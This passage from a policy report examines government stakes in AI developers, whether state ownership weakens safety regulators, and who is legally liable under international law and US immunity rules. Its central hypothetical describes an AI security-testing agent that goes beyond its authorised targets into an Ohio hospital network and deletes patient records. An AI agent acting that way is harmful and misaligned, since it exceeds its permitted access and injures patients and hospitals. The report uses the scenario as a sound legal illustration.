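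Export controls have their own limits. They did not stop Anthropic from using the models internally or training the next ones, and they would have come too late if the company had already published the weights. The government also never had to show that the danger justified a withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the real motive was a long feud over Anthropic's attempt to limit military uses of Claude. That suspicion is hard to test, but officials could have answered it quickly by publishing the test results and the standard that Anthropic failed to meet.

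### What a stake is supposed to buy

The simplest argument for a stake, which OpenAI, Trump and Carney all make, is that it gives citizens some of the gains if AI makes a few companies extremely rich. The sums are modest so far. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth a little over $300 for each American household, and the fund might have had to sell shares to pay out even that, since fast-growing AI companies seldom pay dividends. The US government already has a larger claim on these companies' future profits through its 21% corporate income tax. One advantage of a stake over the tax is that it can rise in value before a company reports any profit.

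Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gives a different reason. He told Soltys that his job is to give companies reasons to stay in the country, after the United States had drawn away Canadian chip designers. Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of Parliament, doubts that Cohere needed the help. He told McIntyre that private money should have been enough if the terms were good for investors. Chambers has a point about the financing, but private investors would have had little reason to insist on a Canadian headquarters.

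A stronger safety argument for a stake is that it can give the government information about the laboratory, though this depends on the terms. The Chinese state fund that owns shares in DeepSeek directly can read board resolutions, while the US government got no such right at Intel. A director would see more than an ordinary shareholder, including plans for a training run, but would owe the laboratory confidentiality, as Microsoft's president does at G42. Under the June order, government testers could spend up to 30 days with a model before its release, which would tell them much more about its dangers than a board seat would.

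Kalash also makes an argument about legitimacy. People distrust the large AI companies, and a public stake might reassure them that the benefits will not all go to founders and investors. But he acknowledges that a company could offer shares as "political insurance". For a laboratory worth hundreds of billions, giving up 1% or 5% may be cheaper than facing strict liability rules or a break-up. He mentions reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing support, so the issue isn't confined to rich countries.

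The main argument against a stake is that the state would profit from releases it ought to delay. Suppose the US government had owned 5% of Anthropic in June 2026. If withdrawing the two models had cut the company's value by 10%, the government would have lost about $4.8 billion on paper. That is small compared with the federal budget, so a determined president would probably have gone ahead anyway. The political consequences could matter more. A minister who had presented the stake as a national success would have to explain why the government had damaged it, and if households were receiving dividends, voters would notice. In other industries, regulators have sometimes been more lenient with publicly owned operators.

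Ownership could also make a government too harsh towards laboratories in which it has no stake. Trump's officials were discussing a stake in OpenAI in the same month that they restricted Anthropic. If the government had already held OpenAI shares, every customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would have added to the value of its investment, and suspicion of a hidden motive would have been much stronger. Taking 5% of every leading developer would reduce this favouritism, but the government would then lose money from any rule that slowed them all down.

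### Does a passive stake avoid the conflict?

To address the conflict, Kalash proposes a passive stake with few or no voting rights, held by a separate fund. Any directors the fund appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. Safety rules would come from general laws, which regulators and courts would enforce.

Giving up its votes removes a government's influence as a shareholder but leaves its financial conflict of interest. Suppose a safety institute finds that a new model can break into hospital computer systems, and it wants the laboratory to delay the release by three months. The government owns a 5% non-voting stake in the laboratory through its finance ministry. The ministry cannot use its shares to support the delay, but it still loses money if the delay lowers their value, and the finance minister can still urge colleagues to let the release go ahead.

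Moving the shares to a separate fund deals with more of the problem. The officials who decide whether to delay a release would not manage the investment, and the fund's managers would have no say in the decision. The separation is imperfect because the same cabinet usually appoints the heads of both bodies. It works best if the regulator's head has a fixed term and must publish reasons for allowing or delaying a release. Canada has part of this arrangement. The corporation that negotiated the Cohere deal answers to the finance minister, not to Solomon, but Carney and Solomon promoted the investment in public.

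Promising to vote with the board, as the US government did at Intel, is worse than having no votes. Suppose other shareholders in a laboratory proposed outside safety tests and the board opposed them. If the government had pledged 9.9% of the votes to the board, the proposal would need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to pass. The government would help management defeat a safety measure while describing itself as passive.

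One could argue that a state that has put billions into a laboratory should be able to stop it from doing something reckless, which a truly passive stake would not allow. A golden share that let the state veto only dangerous releases would allow it, but a regulator could have the same veto over every laboratory, including those that never sold the state a share. In either case, the official who held the veto would need technical advice and a duty to explain each decision, or the veto could become a way of punishing a company for its politics.

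Governments can also get safety terms by contract. Kalash suggests that companies which benefit from public computing, research grants or defence orders should give something back, such as model-safety testing. He also proposes that they place safety documentation in escrow with a third party, who would release it under agreed conditions, for instance if the company failed. Canada could still ask for both before it pays Cohere's later instalments. A laboratory that can raise all the money it needs from private investors has much less reason to agree, so a government would need legislation to impose the same terms on it.

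## Does state ownership make operators safer, or regulators weaker?

A government that passed such a law would have to enforce it against companies it partly owns. A state owner might accept lower profits for more safety, since voters will blame ministers for an accident. But a state regulator might be lenient with a company the state owns, since a fine would come out of public money and a closure would embarrass the government.

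State ownership could make a company safer and its regulator weaker at the same time, and the two effects are easy to confuse. If state-backed data centres received half as many fines as private ones, they might be breaking fewer rules, or regulators might be overlooking more of their violations. A useful study therefore has to count violations and penalties separately. AI safety rules are too new for such a study, so the best evidence comes from power plants, water utilities and mines.

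### Publicly owned plants broke more rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private US facilities that do the same work under the same rules. Their Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Their Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

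| Outcome | Public facilities, compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the clean-air rules | About 9% more likely |
| A serious clean-air breach | About 20% more likely |
| Water: health violations | 14% more |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more |
| A fine after a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

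The absolute differences are modest. The 9% difference is about one percentage point, and the 29% difference is roughly one extra violation per utility every five or six years. Still, the monitoring result is good evidence about management, because polluted source water can cause a health violation at a well-run utility, while a monitoring violation usually means staff took too few samples or reported the results late.

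Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to obstacles facing both utilities and regulators. A city utility that needs new equipment must persuade politicians to pay for it, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. The regulator can hardly close a town's only water supplier. Public agencies are also better at getting exemptions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, then won an exemption through legislation.

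The evidence for lenient regulators is weaker than the evidence for careless operators, because only the result on fines is statistically clear. The clean-air result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included every type of large polluter. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro consider its results broadly consistent with their own. Konisky and Teodoro did not follow facilities through a change of owner, so public plants may have been harder to run in ways the data did not capture.

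Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. The study therefore tests how one government enforces rules against another. Regulators would probably be more lenient in Abu Dhabi, where the same man chairs G42 and the AI council, but these data cannot confirm that.

### Selling nuclear reactors

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors and at those the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.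 They also produced more electricity.

The sellers were already private, so this does not show that private owners are safer than the state. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. The main change was in how the reactors earned money. A utility whose regulated price covered its costs lost little when a reactor stood idle, but the new owners lost electricity sales every day it was shut. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance to avoid shutdowns.

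The result has not held up well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms in the same journal issue. The most cautious reading is that the sales did not make the reactors noticeably less safe. The evidence that they improved safety is fragile because it depends so much on two years.

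Management can also improve without a change of owner. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research on Indian states that moved their coal plants out of large public utilities and into separate companies that the states still owned. Breakdowns and other forced outages fell by 25%. Outages measure reliability, not safety, but the drop suggests that a state can change how its operators behave without selling them.

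### Political ties and Chinese mines

In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. Their data cover 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been at least a vice-mayor of its home city, or an official of similar or higher rank in provincial or central government.

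Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is roughly one death every 14 months instead of one every four years. After adjusting for size, industry, province and other differences, Fisman and Wang still found that connected companies had two to three times the death rate of others. The pattern also appeared within companies when a former official joined or left.

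Adjusting for the state's ownership share did not change the result, even though the state tended to own more of the connected companies. The share itself did not consistently predict deaths. In this sample, having a former vice-mayor in management predicted deaths much better than having a state shareholder.

The former officials seem to have protected their companies from inspection before accidents happened. In years without a death, the rate of major safety violations reported in the press was zero at connected companies and 4.6% at similar unconnected ones. That gap could be due to chance, because such reports were rare. In years with a death, the rate was about 16% for both groups.

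Some provinces then passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their safety targets. Death rates afterwards were 86% lower at connected companies and 30% lower at the rest. Part of this was a general decline, but Fisman and Wang found that the extra deaths at connected companies more or less disappeared. They urge caution because provinces chose whether to adopt the rules. The rules also gave officials a new reason to hide deaths. In a later paper, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang examined the national death limits behind these rules and found that suspiciously few provinces reported totals just above their limit.

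*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) examines who supervises coal mines. Its 2011 draft compares Chinese provinces between 1995 and 2005. The central government left control to the provinces from 1998 to 2000 and kept it before and after. Death rates were higher in the decentralised years, and the increase was larger where the regulator came from the area, which would make collusion with a mine easier. China's coal industry was also in a slump in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that decentralisation caused the increase. The difference between local and outside regulators is stronger evidence, because the slump affected both.

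In 2009 Shanxi province forced private coal mines to merge into larger, mostly state-owned groups, partly to improve safety and partly to stop corrupt officials from profiting. China Labour Bulletin, then a labour rights group in Hong Kong, argued in a commentary that nationalisation would not be enough, given the collusion between officials and businesses. In May 2026 a gas explosion at Shanxi's Liushenyu mine killed at least 82 people. Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest coal mine gas accident in more than a decade. One accident is not enough to judge whether the mergers made Shanxi's mines safer on average, but the mergers clearly did not end hidden mining.

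### Four causes, and where they appear in AI

Only Konisky and Teodoro directly compare public with private owners. Each of the other studies compares groups that differ in some other way, so the studies can't be combined to conclude that state involvement is bad for safety.

| Study | What differs between the groups | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Konisky and Teodoro | Public or private ownership | A Chinese city's computing centre and a private one |
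| Hausman | Regulated or market prices, both under private owners | An operator that moves from a fixed fee to selling computing time |
| Fisman and Wang | Whether a former senior official helps run the company | A developer that hires former officials, whoever owns it |
| Jia and Nie | Central or provincial control of mines | A local regulator checking a developer that its own city funds |

The causes can also have opposing effects. Zhipu has several city shareholders, which might make local officials lenient, but a central agency that owns none of those shares makes the final decision on registering its chatbot. Jia and Nie's result suggests that the first check, by the agency's provincial office, is the weak point. A developer with no state shareholder could be a greater concern if a former vice-mayor ran it.

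### Separating the owner from the regulator

The usual remedy is to make different officials responsible for ownership and regulation. The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, revised in 2024, call for a clear separation between the part of the state that owns companies and the parts that regulate their markets. They also recommend that a single body exercise, or at least coordinate, the ownership role. The main purpose is fair competition, so that a state company does not get more lenient rules than its rivals, but separation should also make it easier to punish a state company for a safety breach.

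The guidelines are not binding, and they apply only to companies that a state controls. They would not cover Canada's stake of about 4% in Cohere or the 5% stake in OpenAI that Washington has discussed.

The Santiago Principles cover the investor instead of the company. A group of countries with sovereign wealth funds agreed these 24 voluntary principles in 2008, when Western governments feared that such funds would invest for political reasons. Under the principles, a fund's managers should work independently of the government, and the fund should disclose any aims other than financial return. It should not use privileged government information to compete with private investors. For example, if a safety institute found a serious flaw in a rival's unreleased model, the state's fund should not learn of it and sell its shares in the rival.

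A fund could follow all 24 principles without trying to make the companies it owns safer. It could vote for whatever release schedule made the most money, as long as it had disclosed its general approach to voting.

The United States and China have both tried separating promotion from safety regulation in older industries. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from it. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes these jobs as in many ways incompatible. Congress split the agency in 1974, giving safety regulation to the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. Rothwell's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (1992) recounts that a fast-changing industry and a series of accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, then overwhelmed the NRC's staff.

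China's coal ministry was once responsible for both raising output and keeping mines safe. In 2001 the government created a separate safety administration, but Fisman and Wang report that local safety boards still did most of the enforcement, and those boards could depend on officials whose careers rested on growth. A separate national regulator does little if the local inspector's boss still wants the mine to stay open. The promotion rules appear to have worked better because they changed what those officials wanted.

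### Indonesia's AI fund

Indonesia's plan for state investment in AI is a good test of the remedy. In August 2025 its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs published a draft roadmap that proposed a "sovereign AI fund" for 2027 to 2029. The fund's main manager would be Danantara, a sovereign wealth fund that President Prabowo Subianto launched in February 2025. Danantara also holds the government's main stakes in state-owned companies, including the telecoms operator Telkom, which runs data centres.

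Danantara would own the shares and the ministry would regulate the products, so the roles are formally separate. The ministry can also act quickly. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. But xAI is a foreign company that Danantara had not funded. The ministry would find it much harder to block a chatbot that Danantara had paid for under the ministry's own roadmap.

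Overlapping appointments also weaken the separation. Danantara's first chief executive, Rosan Roeslani, was investment minister at the same time. In October 2025 a new law replaced the ministry for state-owned enterprises with a regulatory agency, and Prabowo chose Danantara's chief operating officer, Dony Oskaria, to lead it. Oskaria would oversee the rules for state companies while helping to run their main shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with the OECD guidelines. The communications ministry, the agency and Danantara all answer to the president, who would probably have to settle any serious dispute over an unsafe model. Unlike Abu Dhabi, Indonesia has an elected parliament that can question ministers in public about how they handled such a dispute.

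Indonesia has a reason to fix this, because it is trying to join the OECD, which reviews candidates against its standards. The simplest change would be to bar anyone with a post at Danantara from running a regulator. A separate AI safety office with an independent head would help more. Danantara might hold only minority stakes in AI start-ups, so these rules would have to cover every company it invests in, not just those it controls.

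### How far the findings apply to AI

The evidence on lenient regulators probably applies to AI better than the evidence on careless operators. The public utilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied broke more rules partly because they struggled to raise money. Some Chinese cities with idle computing centres have the same problem, but a rich fund such as MGX does not. Even when the owner is rich, officials would dislike punishing a company whose success they had promised.

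Hausman's proposed mechanism depends on a regulator that can close a plant and an owner that loses money when the plant is closed. A developer that sells access to a closed model is in a similar position, since a forced withdrawal stops its sales. A computing centre with few paying tenants would lose little revenue if it were closed, and a regulator can't withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights. Hausman also warned that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to shut down for good. A developer running out of cash could skip tests for the same reason.

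The biggest obstacle to measuring these effects is that serious harms are rare. Konisky and Teodoro needed more than 49,000 yearly records to detect a difference of one percentage point in clean-air violations, and there are only a few dozen leading AI developers. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she counted smaller events, such as fires, assuming that they correlate with the larger risk. Researchers could count break-ins, failed safeguards and unauthorised actions by AI agents in the same way. But developers often detect such events themselves, so a low count may only mean that a company isn't looking for them, and officials who had to meet an incident target to get promoted might prefer that it didn't look.

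The argument that state ownership makes operators more careful is weaker when the harm falls abroad. A mine explosion usually kills local people, and local officials have to face their families. If someone uses a Gulf developer's model to attack a hospital in Brazil, Brazil bears the damage while the state owner keeps the revenue. Foreign regulators could partly make up for this because they have no investment to protect. The EU's AI Office, for example, could restrict a state-backed foreign model in Europe at no cost to its own budget.

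Researchers could still look for favouritism before a disaster, because paperwork failures are far more common than catastrophes. The EU and South Korea already require some developers to assess their models and report on them. If regulators published a list of every late or missing report, with the company's state shareholders and the penalty, outsiders could see whether state-backed companies broke the rules more often and whether they received lighter penalties.

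## Who is legally responsible when a jointly owned AI system causes harm?

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule, but the fine normally goes to the government, not to the people the company's AI system harmed. To get compensation, those people need to find someone who is legally responsible and able to pay.

Suppose a joint venture runs a data centre. A subsidiary of the host country's sovereign wealth fund owns 40% of the venture, the private company that operates the machines owns 35%, and a foreign investor owns 25%. The joint venture hosts an AI agent that looks for security holes in its customers' computer systems. A billing company in Ireland pays to use the agent, which finds a connection from the company's system to a hospital network in Ohio. The hospitals never agreed to a test, but the agent continues into their network and deletes patient records, and the hospitals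 have to cancel operations.

The US government could claim that the fund's home state is responsible under international law. Separately, the hospitals could try to sue the joint venture or the state in an American court. The two claims depend on different tests, and a fact that makes the state responsible can also make the state harder to sue.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible under international law for an act that counts as its own (a test called attribution) and breaches one of its international obligations. Unless a treaty sets a special rule, lawyers use articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances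 by early 2010 in which international courts and similar bodies had referred to them.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts, the police and local governments. If a Chinese district government ran the agent itself, causing the damage in Ohio would be China's act, even if the district was doing business for profit and Beijing didn't know. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) adds that this is true whether a person or software carried out the action, so a ministry could not blame its software. A state also can't avoid responsibility by denying official status to a body that in practice acts as one of its organs. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to a government council, is therefore more likely than G42 to count as a state organ. Article 4 does not cover the joint venture, because it is a separate company with mostly private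 owners.

Article 5 covers companies and other bodies to which the law has given some governmental authority, but only while they use that authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its use of those powers counts as the state's act, but its ticket sales do not. If a law let a jointly owned company's AI agent decide visa applications, a refusal would count as the state's act. Selling security tests to an Irish billing company would not count under Article 5, because that is ordinary business.

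Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them and helped them choose targets. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for all the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

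In 1999 the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. In a 2007 case about the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice kept its own "effective control" test, which required proof of control or instructions for each operation. The choice of legal test would make little difference to the joint venture. Because the other two shareholders can outvote it, a shareholder with 40% of the votes does not have overall control of the company, let alone effective control of one security test.

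Even full ownership would not by itself make a state responsible for a company's conduct. According to the Commission, international law generally respects the separation between a company and its shareholders, including when the shareholder is a state. A tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States applied this principle to Iran's national oil company, which had taken over an American firm's property. It found that the seizure was not Iran's act because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. But the same tribunal held Iran responsible when a dairy company withheld dividends from its American shareholders, because the state had used its control of the company to get a particular result.

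Some tribunals have been more generous to claimants. In a hotel operator's case against Egypt, the tribunal was willing to attribute to Egypt the acts of a state-owned company that had helped to privatise the tourism industry, even if no law had formally given the company public powers. But the Egyptian government owned the whole company and controlled it closely, so the decision would not help much against a state with a 40% stake.

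Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for a private act if it later adopts the act as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders decided to keep the hostages, which made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Approval alone is not enough, so the attack would remain private if a minister in the joint venture's home state only praised the agent's technical skill. But if the government ordered the operator to keep the agent inside the hospital network, it would probably have adopted the attack from then on.

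Besides attributing the deletion to the other state, the US government would have to show that the deletion broke an international obligation. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer network is always unlawful, although damage to hospitals would strengthen the American case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, so the two governments would more likely negotiate. Any payment would go to the US government, and the hospitals would depend on it to pass the money on.

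### Failing to prevent the harm

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to stop a private company from harming another country. International lawyers call the standard of care due diligence. In the best-known case, from 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

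*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from the case. The state must know about the potential harm and have a real chance of preventing or reducing it by reasonable action. An attack coming from a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it.

Suppose the agent is still deleting records on Monday, when the US government warns the home state and sends logs that identify the data centre. The police could order the operator to stop the agent that morning. If they wait until Friday, the state may be responsible for the records lost in between. It would not be responsible for the earlier losses unless officials already knew of the danger. A state that made a serious effort would have met its duty even if the effort failed.

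The 40% stake matters more here than it does for attribution, because the state can learn about the agent's behavior through it. The fund's representative on the joint venture's board might have read a report, months earlier, that the agent kept straying into other companies' networks. The state could reply that a company director is not a government official, but that argument would be much weaker at G42, whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser.

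A duty based on knowledge may reward a state for not looking. UN government experts partly addressed this in 2021 by expecting a state to act once it was aware of an attack or had received a notification in good faith, but they did not expect it to monitor everything on its territory. The International Court of Justice has been more demanding about the environment. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the Court requires states to make rules for public and private operators, enforce them and monitor compliance. If courts applied this standard to AI, the home state would have to supervise its data centres before anything went wrong, whoever owned them.

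It is not clear that they would. The UN experts' standard is voluntary, and governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for computer attacks. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Penelope Ridings, who leads that work, has written a first report, which the UN General Assembly was due to debate from late October 2026. States have been slow to agree on this subject, and the Commission's projects usually take years.

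*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could threaten human existence, even though scientists disagree about the danger. On this view, developers deserve more blame if they go ahead knowing that they can't predict a system's effects, and after a deadly attack the state must investigate and prosecute the people responsible. The argument rests partly on the right to life. That part is more convincing for victims in the developer's own country than for patients in Ohio, because a state's human rights duties mainly protect people under its jurisdiction.

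The duty of due diligence depends largely on territory, so it can fall on a state that owns little of the company. If a similar agent ran at Fouju, France would be the obvious state to stop it, even though MGX owns much more of Campus IA than Bpifrance does. The United States could still argue that the UAE had enough influence through MGX to help stop it.

### Can the hospitals sue?

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states and their "instrumentalities" from lawsuits in American courts unless an exception applies. A company counts as an instrumentality if it is legally separate from the state and is either a state organ or majority-owned by the state. American companies and companies from a third country don't qualify.

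U.S. courts once disagreed about whether a state company's subsidiaries also qualified for immunity. One federal appeals court extended immunity down the whole corporate chain, while another limited it to the first company (Lang and Bales, *The Immunity of Foreign Subsidiaries under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act*, 2015). The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Farm workers from Latin America had sued Dole over injuries from a pesticide, and Dole brought into the case two Israeli chemical companies that Israel had owned through other companies. The Court held that a company qualifies only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares, even if the state controls the company in other ways.

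The joint venture fails this test because the state's stake is too small and is indirect. Because the stake is indirect, the venture would fail even if the fund's subsidiary owned all of it. Campus IA is a French company, so it could not be an instrumentality of the UAE no matter how much of it MGX owned. Saudi Arabia's Humain is a closer case. The Public Investment Fund is its majority owner, so Humain would probably meet the ownership test only if a court treated the fund as part of the Saudi state.

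A company without a state majority can still try to qualify as a state organ. Courts usually consider why the state created the company and how closely it supervises the work. A joint venture would be a weak candidate if it sells services abroad and a private shareholder operates its machines.

In Dole, the U.S. Supreme Court also held that a company's status as an instrumentality depends on who owns it when the plaintiff files the suit, not when the harm occurs. A state could therefore turn the joint venture into an instrumentality by directly buying a majority of its shares after the attack but before the hospitals sued.

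### When state ownership makes a lawsuit easier

Without immunity, the joint venture is in the same position as any other foreign company. It still has a good defence, because the US Constitution normally requires a defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. The joint venture sold its service to an Irish company and could argue that it never directed any business at Ohio. The hospitals might lose on this point without presenting their evidence about the agent.

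A company with majority state ownership might not be able to use this defence. Antrix, which belongs to the Indian government, lost an arbitration over a cancelled satellite deal and owed more than half a billion dollars. A lower court blocked the claim because Antrix had too little connection with the United States, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *CC/Devas v. Antrix* in June 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Additional “Minimum Contacts” Requirement For Personal Jurisdiction* (2025) explains that under the Act, an American court has power over the defendant whenever an exception to immunity applies and the plaintiff has properly served the legal papers. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Narrowly on Foreign Arbitration Awards* (2025) notes that the justices left open whether the Constitution might require more.

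If the home state directly owned 51% of the joint venture, the hospitals would need an exception to immunity but might not have to show minimum contacts. The obvious choice is the exception for commercial activity, which covers business in the United States as well as acts abroad that are connected with business abroad and have a "direct effect" in the United States. To decide whether an activity is commercial, courts look at what kind of activity it was, not why the state did it. In 1992 the Supreme Court treated Argentina's sale of bonds as commercial because private companies sell bonds too, even though Argentina had issued them to stabilise its currency. Private companies also sell security tests, and the deletion of records in Ohio is probably a direct effect.

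### Who would have to pay?

A judgment against the joint venture would not normally let the hospitals collect from the state. In a 1983 case about Bancec, a Cuban state bank, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume a government's companies are separate from the government and from each other. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption by showing that the state controls the company so extensively that the company is merely its agent, or that treating them as separate would cause fraud or injustice. The Court disregarded the separation in that case because Cuba had dissolved Bancec and would otherwise have collected on Bancec's claim against an American bank without having to answer for seizing the American bank's Cuban branches. Nothing similar has happened at the joint venture, and a 40% stake gives the state far less than extensive control.

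The other shareholders have similar protection, since investors normally risk only the money they put in. But the private operator could be liable for its own carelessness, for instance if its staff ignored an alarm while the agent was crossing into the hospital network. That liability would come from running the machines rather than from its 35% stake in the company. The billing company might also be liable if it had given the agent passwords for systems it did not own.

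*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This would stop companies from using an agent's autonomy as an excuse. The approach works well if the operator is rich, but in many joint ventures the party with the most money is a passive state fund that could not have stopped the agent. Requiring the operator to carry insurance would be a better way to compensate those harmed than making the fund pay for decisions it didn't make. The EU's AI Act likewise puts no duties on shareholders.

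The hospitals might still struggle to collect. If the joint venture had no money in the United States, they would have to ask courts in its home country to enforce the American judgment. Those courts might be reluctant because the country's sovereign fund indirectly owned 40% of the venture.

### If a ministry ordered the deployment

In a variation of this case, the shareholdings stay the same, but a ministry worried about the security of its own hospitals' suppliers orders the joint venture to deploy the agent against several foreign companies, including the Irish one.

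| Test | No government order | A ministry ordered the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: state organs | Not met | Met for the order itself |
| Article 5: governmental authority | Not met | Not met, unless a law gave the company public powers |
| Article 8: instructions or control | Not met | Met for what the ministry ordered; arguable for the damage in Ohio |
| Article 11: later adoption | Only if the state makes the attack its own | The same |
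| Due diligence | Depends on when officials learned of the danger | Easier to prove, because the ministry knew about the deployment |
| Joint venture's immunity in US courts | None | Probably still none |
| State's immunity in US courts | Immune, with little reason to sue it | Probably immune, although now an obvious target |

The biggest change is under Article 8. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, from the Berne Union, an association of export credit and investment insurers, points out that a state's instructions can make any type of activity attributable to the state, including commercial work. The instructions would have the same effect whatever the size of the state's stake, even if it owned nothing.

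However, the ministry did not order anyone to delete hospital records in Ohio. In the Commission's view, a state that gives a company lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. The state's responsibility depends on whether the damage was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the ministry allowed tests only on companies that had agreed to them, the damage probably went beyond the mission. If it told the joint venture to break in without permission and follow every connection, the damage was much more likely incidental to the mission. If officials had effective control of the operation while it ran, the deletion would count as the state's act even if the agent ignored an instruction to leave other networks alone.

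*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* treats attribution as settled for a state's own systems and concludes that autonomy mainly complicates individual responsibility. That is right for an agent that a ministry runs itself, but less convincing when a company runs the agent, because autonomy makes it harder to say what the ministry's instructions covered. A human tester told to find every weakness will usually understand that an unrelated hospital is off limits, but an agent may not. If officials should have foreseen that the agent might cause the damage, courts could reasonably treat it as incidental to the instructions and hold the state responsible. Otherwise, a state could avoid responsibility by giving vague orders to unpredictable systems.

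The order helps the US government much more than it helps the hospitals. The hospitals could now name the ministry as a defendant, but a ministry is part of the state and has immunity. An order to probe foreign companies for national security looks governmental, so the exception for commercial activity would probably not apply. The hospitals could argue that the ministry was simply buying a service, which would be more plausible if it had paid the normal price. Another exception covers some injuries in the United States, but an appeals court in Washington read it narrowly in 2017. The court dismissed a case alleging that Ethiopia had infected a computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad.

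The joint venture could not easily claim the ministry's immunity. NSO Group, a private Israeli spyware company, argued that it was immune from a lawsuit by WhatsApp because it worked for foreign governments. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021 because the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not protect private companies like NSO. The joint venture might therefore have to pay for harm caused by an operation that the ministry ordered. A cautious private operator would ask the ministry to promise in writing to cover such losses before carrying out the order.

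The US government would have to prove that the order existed and came from the state, and a written promise would also be useful evidence of this. Proving the order's source could be difficult at G42, where Sheikh Tahnoon could give an order from any of his posts. The Commission attributes an official's acts to the state when he appears to act in an official capacity, even if he abuses his powers, but not when his conduct is purely private. An instruction on a ministry's letterhead would be easy to classify as official, but a remark at a board meeting could be official or private.

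## Do today's international safety commitments reach these entities?

The Ohio hospitals could sue only after the agent had deleted their records. Safety commitments are meant to prevent such harm by having developers promise how they will test their models and when they will withhold one. Five sets of commitments, made between 2024 and 2026, are relevant to jointly owned entities. Joining any of them is voluntary for developers, and only the EU's is backed by law.

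### Who promised what

Sixteen developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer will test for, how much risk it will tolerate and what it will do if a model exceeds that limit. The developers' strongest promise is that they won't develop or deploy a model at all if they can't bring its risks below the limit.

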